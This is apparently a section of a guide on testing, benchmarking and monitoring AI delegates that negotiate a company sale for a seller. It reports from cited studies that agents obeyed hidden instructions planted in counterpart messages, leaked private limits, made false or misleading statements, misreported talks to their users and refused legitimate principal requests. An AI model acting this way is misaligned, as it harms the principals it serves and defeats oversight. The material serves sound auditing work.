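Their descriptions tell the model to be cautious only with its own resources and to follow a user's attitude to risk when handling the user's money. The trained caution carried over less strongly to a user's money than to the model's own computing time. But it also carried over weakly to decisions about saving lives, which the instruction did not mention, so the instruction may not be why the model was less cautious with a user's money.

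Confusing the two would be expensive. Unless given another figure, the trained models use an α of 0.01 per dollar, about 1,200 times the α in the seller's mandate. At 0.01, a 90 percent chance of gaining $40,000 is worth $230, and a 60 percent chance of gaining $70,000 is worth $92. A delegate that applied this default to the seller's money would accept a final offer of $1,000,300 instead of making either demand. The developer could catch the mistake before the talks by asking the delegate whether it would take a sure $300 for the seller over a 90 percent chance of $40,000.

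## Testing and auditing the delegate

Asking about a sure $300 would catch a delegate whose caution is wrong by a factor of a thousand. Smaller errors, and misconduct that appears only under pressure, take more tests to find. The developer can start with choices between gambles, which are easy to run, and then simulate negotiations. The checks should continue once the delegate begins real negotiations.

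### Gambles at several stakes

The tester can estimate the delegate's α by offering it a gamble and varying a sure alternative until it switches. Under the seller's mandate, with α at 0.0082 per $1,000, an even chance of $100,000 or nothing is worth $40,000, so the delegate should prefer the gamble to a sure $37,000 but take a sure $43,000 over the gamble. A delegate that picks the sure amount both times is too cautious, though it would pass a test for recklessness alone.

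The sums in a test must match those in the real deal, because a risk-aversion coefficient measured on small sums would be useless for the sale of a firm. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* offered models gambles with average payoffs from $10 to $10 million. To avoid the risk, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5 percent of the average payoff in the $10 gambles and about 15 percent in the $10 million gambles. Under CARA, the first figure implies an α of about 0.04 per dollar, and the second implies an α about 300,000 times smaller.

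The questions must also state whose money is at risk. In the same tests, Kimi K3 valued a gamble worth 10 tokens on average at 9.6 when the tokens were its own and at 7.8 when they belonged to a person. GPT-5.6 Sol valued it at 9.5 in both cases.

Rewording each question shows whether the answer is stable. Rewording hardly affected GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Opus 5's certainty equivalent moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts were presented together or one at a time. Answers that are stable under rewording can still change with the stakes, as Gemini's did. These gambles all had even odds, so the tester should add some with odds the delegate will face, such as 60 or 90 percent.

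The form of the question also affects how models answer. Dhoot and colleagues asked models to divide a budget freely instead of choosing from a menu. Models that had learned caution from menus often answered as if they were still choosing from a menu, and put the whole budget on the gamble.

### Simulated negotiations

Choices between gambles predict bargaining poorly, so the tester should next watch the delegate negotiate. They should run the same cases several times and change one thing at a time.

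| Test | What the tester changes | Failure to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Soft counterpart | It is friendly and concedes quickly | Needless concessions in return |
| Tough counterpart | It opens low and makes "final" offers | Giving way at once, or leaving a good deal |
| Deceptive counterpart | It invents deadlines or hides instructions in its messages | Believing or obeying it |
| Threatening counterpart | It makes real threats in some runs and pointless ones in others | Treating both alike, or threatening back |
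| No possible deal | The buyer's limit is below the seller's | Agreeing anyway |
| Reworded mandate | The facts stay the same | A different result |
| Swapped roles | The delegate buys instead of selling | Favoring one side |
| Principal present or absent | A simulated seller answers questions | False reports, or wishes presented as limits |

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) used a similar design. Seventeen open-weight models negotiated refunds, rents and private sales against a scripted counterpart that tried seven approaches on each case. Hidden instructions, such as a fake compliance check that asked for a passport number, had the largest effect, raising the share of negotiations with a breach by 16 percentage points compared with a cooperative counterpart. False deadlines and invented legal caps changed that share by at most one point. In some cases the principal tightened the limit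 partway through, and 13 percent of the agreements reached afterward met the old limit but not the new one. The tester should therefore change the mandate during some of the negotiations.

Swapping roles can reveal a large bias. When Liang and Xu paired the strongest models of different companies, switching which one was the seller changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. The format also affected the split. GPT-5-mini buyers got 42 percent of the gain when the agents could write messages and 51 percent when they could exchange only numbers.

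The tester should also vary what each side knows. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five models haggled over groceries. When the buyer knew both sides' price limits and the seller knew only its own, the buyer had the advantage in theory, but the seller got 62 to 68 percent of the surplus. Pan and colleagues found more misconduct when a user took part, so tests without one can miss it.

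Invented cases can still be informative. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the made-up prices in TERMS-Bench with those of 831 Amazon products, the ranking of 11 models stayed much the same. A developer could substitute its own price data in the same way.

### What to record

For each negotiation, the tester should record:

- whether it broke down although a deal was possible
- the share of the surplus the delegate won
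- how far the accepted price was from the principal's reservation value
- how the delegate conceded
- any breach of the mandate
- any false statement, to either side

Pan and colleagues measure the average concession by dividing the gap between the first and last offers by the number of offers after the first. A seller's delegate that opens at $1.09 million and reaches $1.05 million four offers later has conceded $10,000 per offer on average. Comparing final prices with the delegate's reservation value can help detect leaks. A delegate that keeps closing within $1,000 of that limit has probably revealed it or given way too easily.

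Price alone would hide most of this. Suppose three delegates each handle many sales like the seller's, with these results:

| Delegate | Deals closed | Average gain per deal | Average gain overall | Value to the seller (α = 0.0082) | Average if failure costs an extra $60,000 | Talks with a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 95% | $48,000 | $45,600 | $45,100 | $42,600 | 0% |
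| Hard-line | 60% | $76,000 | $45,600 | $39,800 | $21,600 | 0% |
| Dishonest | 95% | $48,000 | $45,600 | $45,100 | $42,600 | 30% |

Ranking the delegates by sale price would put the hard-line one first by $28,000, although its average gain is the same and it loses eight times as many sales. The steady and dishonest delegates score the same on every financial measure, but the dishonest one may expose the seller to a lawsuit.

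Real models show similar gaps. The five models that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested closed at least 97.5 percent of their deals. But when only one side knew both sides' limits, that side's honesty scores averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. On this scale, 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true statements, and 2 means withholding information without lying. In Liu's tests, 48 percent of agreements involved at least one breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality.

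Small differences between delegates take more negotiations to detect than large ones. For example, a tester needs about 435 negotiations with each delegate to have an 80 percent chance of telling a 5 percent breakdown rate from a 10 percent one.

### How much 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the delegate gets through 300 independent trials without breaching its mandate. If its true breach rate were 1 percent, the chance of such a clean record would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. The trials therefore support a breach rate below about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. For n clean trials, the upper limit is

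1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, gives limits of 13.9 percent after 20 clean trials and 5.8 percent after 50.

An upper limit of 1 percent on the breach rate is too high when one breach is ruinous. At that rate, a company with 500 negotiations a year would almost certainly have at least one breach. If each breach cost $10 million, the average cost would be $100,000 per negotiation, as much as the whole surplus in the sale of the firm. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 trials without a breach. For breaches this serious, a limit built into the software or a requirement that a person sign gives better protection than more testing.

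The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Testers often write a few scenarios and reword each one many times, and a delegate that handles one version well will probably handle the others. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the usual approximate correction:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of versions of each scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. For the same 300 clean trials, the correction gives:

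| Design | ρ | Effective trials | Upper limit on breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 different scenarios | – | 300 | 1.0% |
| 30 scenarios, 10 versions each | 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 30 scenarios, 10 versions each | 0.48 | 56 | 5.2% |
| 30 scenarios, 10 versions each | 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

*ClawsBench* (2026) measured the figure of 0.48 between repeated attempts by AI agents at the same office task. An early draft of *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) put the upper limit on an event's rate at 2.65 percent after 141 trials in which it never occurred. Those trials came from only 12 setups, and correcting for this raised the limit to as much as 41.7 percent. A tester with a budget for 300 trials should therefore write 300 different cases.

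No formula corrects for conditions that the tests left out. If one real negotiation in ten has a deadline and none of the tests did, the delegate could breach its mandate every time there is a deadline and still have a perfect test record. Stakes matter too, since a model that Zhang and colleagues trained to be cautious on small gambles was much less reliable at astronomical stakes. Counterparts also don't behave like random draws, because one who finds a trick that works can repeat it and tell others.

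A published figure of zero breaches means little unless readers know how many trials the tester ran and how they were chosen. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared such figures from AI developers. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of a single task, while Anthropic's counted tasks, each attempted 30 times.

### Loyalty benchmarks and model judges

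*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) presents PrincipalBench, a benchmark that tests whether an agent stays loyal to its principal. The model talks to its principal in one conversation and to a probing counterpart in another. Some of its 75 items test whether the model reveals a secret, gives way under pressure, hints that the principal is in a hurry or puts a private limit in a draft. In others, the principal makes an ordinary request, such as a summary of their own notes, so a model that refuses everything also fails.

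Li and Shi tested 13 models, which newer ones have since replaced. Nine failed in at most about 20 percent of runs, while GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B failed in 54 to 75 percent. Those three mostly failed by refusing legitimate requests, and they leaked secrets in 3 percent of runs, compared with 12 percent for the nine. The overall score would mislead a seller who worries mainly about leaks, so the developer should check the rates of leaks and refusals separately.

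Liu's benchmark is useful because software uses the log to check for breaches and the counterpart exploits whatever the agent reveals. The best of the 17 models got the right outcome without a breach in 75 percent of cases and the worst in 6 percent, compared with 92 percent for a simple rule-based program. Models revealed the principal's limit far more often than they broke it. The tests covered only mid-sized open-weight models, so they don't show how the strongest commercial models would do.

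Both benchmarks are useful for ruling out poor models, but they can't replace tests with the principal's own mandate. Neither used human counterparts, who may apply kinds of pressure that a script or a language model does not.

PrincipalBench also relies partly on language models as judges. Three judges gave the same verdicts on all 60 clear-cut transcripts. On borderline transcripts from a small model that Li and Shi had trained to be more loyal, two judges agreed barely more often than chance. Failures fell from 47.8 to 39.2 out of 108 after training in one judge's scoring, a significant improvement, but only from 42.6 to 41.4 in the other's, which could easily be chance.

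Software should check anything it can compare with a number, such as a price or a reported offer. When a model judges the rest, people should also grade a sample that includes borderline cases and see how often the model agrees with them. It helps if the judge comes from a different developer than the agent being tested. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to grade the honesty of models that included GPT-5.2 itself.

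### Explanations and internal signals

A tester can ask the delegate why it made a choice, but the answer is only a hypothesis. In one scenario from *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Opus 5 managed a teachers' pension fund. It calculated that the riskier investment had the higher average return, then chose the safer one and cited the fund's obligations to retirees. The researchers caution that such explanations may not reflect what produced the choice. The tester can test the explanation by removing the obligations from the scenario and seeing whether the choice changes.

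Interpretability researchers try to infer a model's attitudes from its internal activity. Zhang and colleagues made their model more cautious by adjusting this activity, so it clearly affects caution, but that finding falls far short of a way to measure α. An auditor might use an internal signal as an alarm if tests had shown that it usually precedes misconduct, but the absence of an alarm would not prove that the model was behaving well.

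### After the delegate starts work

Software can check the terms of every deal, but someone also has to read transcripts. If a delegate makes false statements in 2 percent of its talks, a reviewer who reads 50 random transcripts has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one of those talks. With 150 transcripts, the chance is 95 percent. The reviewer should also read transcripts of failed negotiations, because these end without a price to check.

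The delegate's reports need checking against a log it cannot edit, since agents in the experiment by Pan and colleagues sometimes misreported the talks to their users. Software can compare every offer in a report with the logged messages before the principal decides anything.

Updates can change how honest a delegate is and how well it negotiates. Li and Shi cite Anthropic's account of the update from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, found that this training contributed to dishonesty, and removed it. Opus 4.8 was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained models to make a profit, the models got better deals but became less honest.

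A provider may also update a model without announcing it. *CatchBench* (2026) points out that the model name a provider returns does not show which version answered. Li and Shi had to exclude GPT-5-nano because its results on the same items differed by more than 70 percentage points between direct access and access through an intermediary.

The developer should therefore keep a fixed set of cases and rerun it on a schedule and after every known change. Suppose the old version fails to close 15 of 300 cases and the new one fails to close 26. If the two runs are treated as separate samples, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7 or 8 percent of the time. But because both versions ran the same cases, the developer can use McNemar's test, which counts only the cases where the results differ. If the new version lost 15 deals that the old one had closed and closed 4 that the old one had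 lost, a split this uneven would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time.

Anyone running many negotiations should decide in advance what will suspend the delegate. Reasonable triggers include:

- an attempt to agree to terms outside the mandate, even if software blocked it
- a threat, or a false statement of fact
- a report that does not match the log
- 11 or more failures in 100 negotiations when 5 is normal, which would happen by chance only about 1 percent of the time
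- any change of model, provider or instructions that nobody has tested

A person should then take over the open negotiations, since switching off a delegate just before a deadline could cause a breakdown. Someone selling one firm will never have 100 negotiations to monitor, so the equivalent safeguard is to read the whole transcript before signing.

### Proving the delegate's traits to others

Some dispositions, such as a policy of refusing to give in to threats, help the principal only if the counterpart believes the delegate has them. The developer can easily publish a specification of how its delegates are meant to behave, which lets outsiders look for violations. But the counterpart can't tell from the specification whether this particular delegate follows it.

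An independent tester could certify the delegate instead. A useful certificate would state the exact version, the date, the number of trials, the kinds of counterpart and the largest stakes. If the developer pays the tester, the counterpart has some reason to discount the result.

Certification does not prove that the certified version of the delegate is the one negotiating. Verified execution addresses this by having a secure processor sign a record of the model, code and instructions that it ran. The counterpart still needs the certificate, because the record does not show how the delegate behaves. The principal must also be unable to change the instructions during the talks, because the record would not cover the new ones.

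Proving some of a delegate's traits to the other side would hurt the principal. A buyer who knew the α of the seller's delegate and the delegate's estimate of the odds could calculate that it values holding out at $41,500. The buyer could then offer slightly more than $1.0415 million and expect the delegate to accept. Likewise, a buyer who learns that a delegate will accept several fairness norms can insist on the one that gives the lowest price.

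The reservation value is the most sensitive figure. The rule-based program's share of the available gain fell from 70 percent to zero when Liu added one sentence to its messages revealing its limit. This was a worst case because the scripted counterpart always offered exactly that limit. The language models that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested failed to profit from access to a seller's limit, but a principal cannot count on meeting such a weak opponent.

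Full information on both sides does not guarantee easier negotiations. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), copies of the same model negotiating with each other made final offers in 17 of 30 cases when both had full information, compared with 5 of 30 when each had only its own figure and the information that a profitable price existed.

A delegate can also reveal its limit without stating it. *Loyal Agents* (2026) counts any private information that an outsider can infer from what the agent reveals as a leak. A developer can test for this by showing transcripts to another model and checking whether they improve that model's guesses at the limit.

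The seller can therefore safely prove that the delegate makes no false statements, refuses threats and cannot sign a deal, while keeping the delegate's α and the reservation value private. An auditor or regulator who needs those figures to judge the delegate's conduct can receive them in confidence after the talks end.
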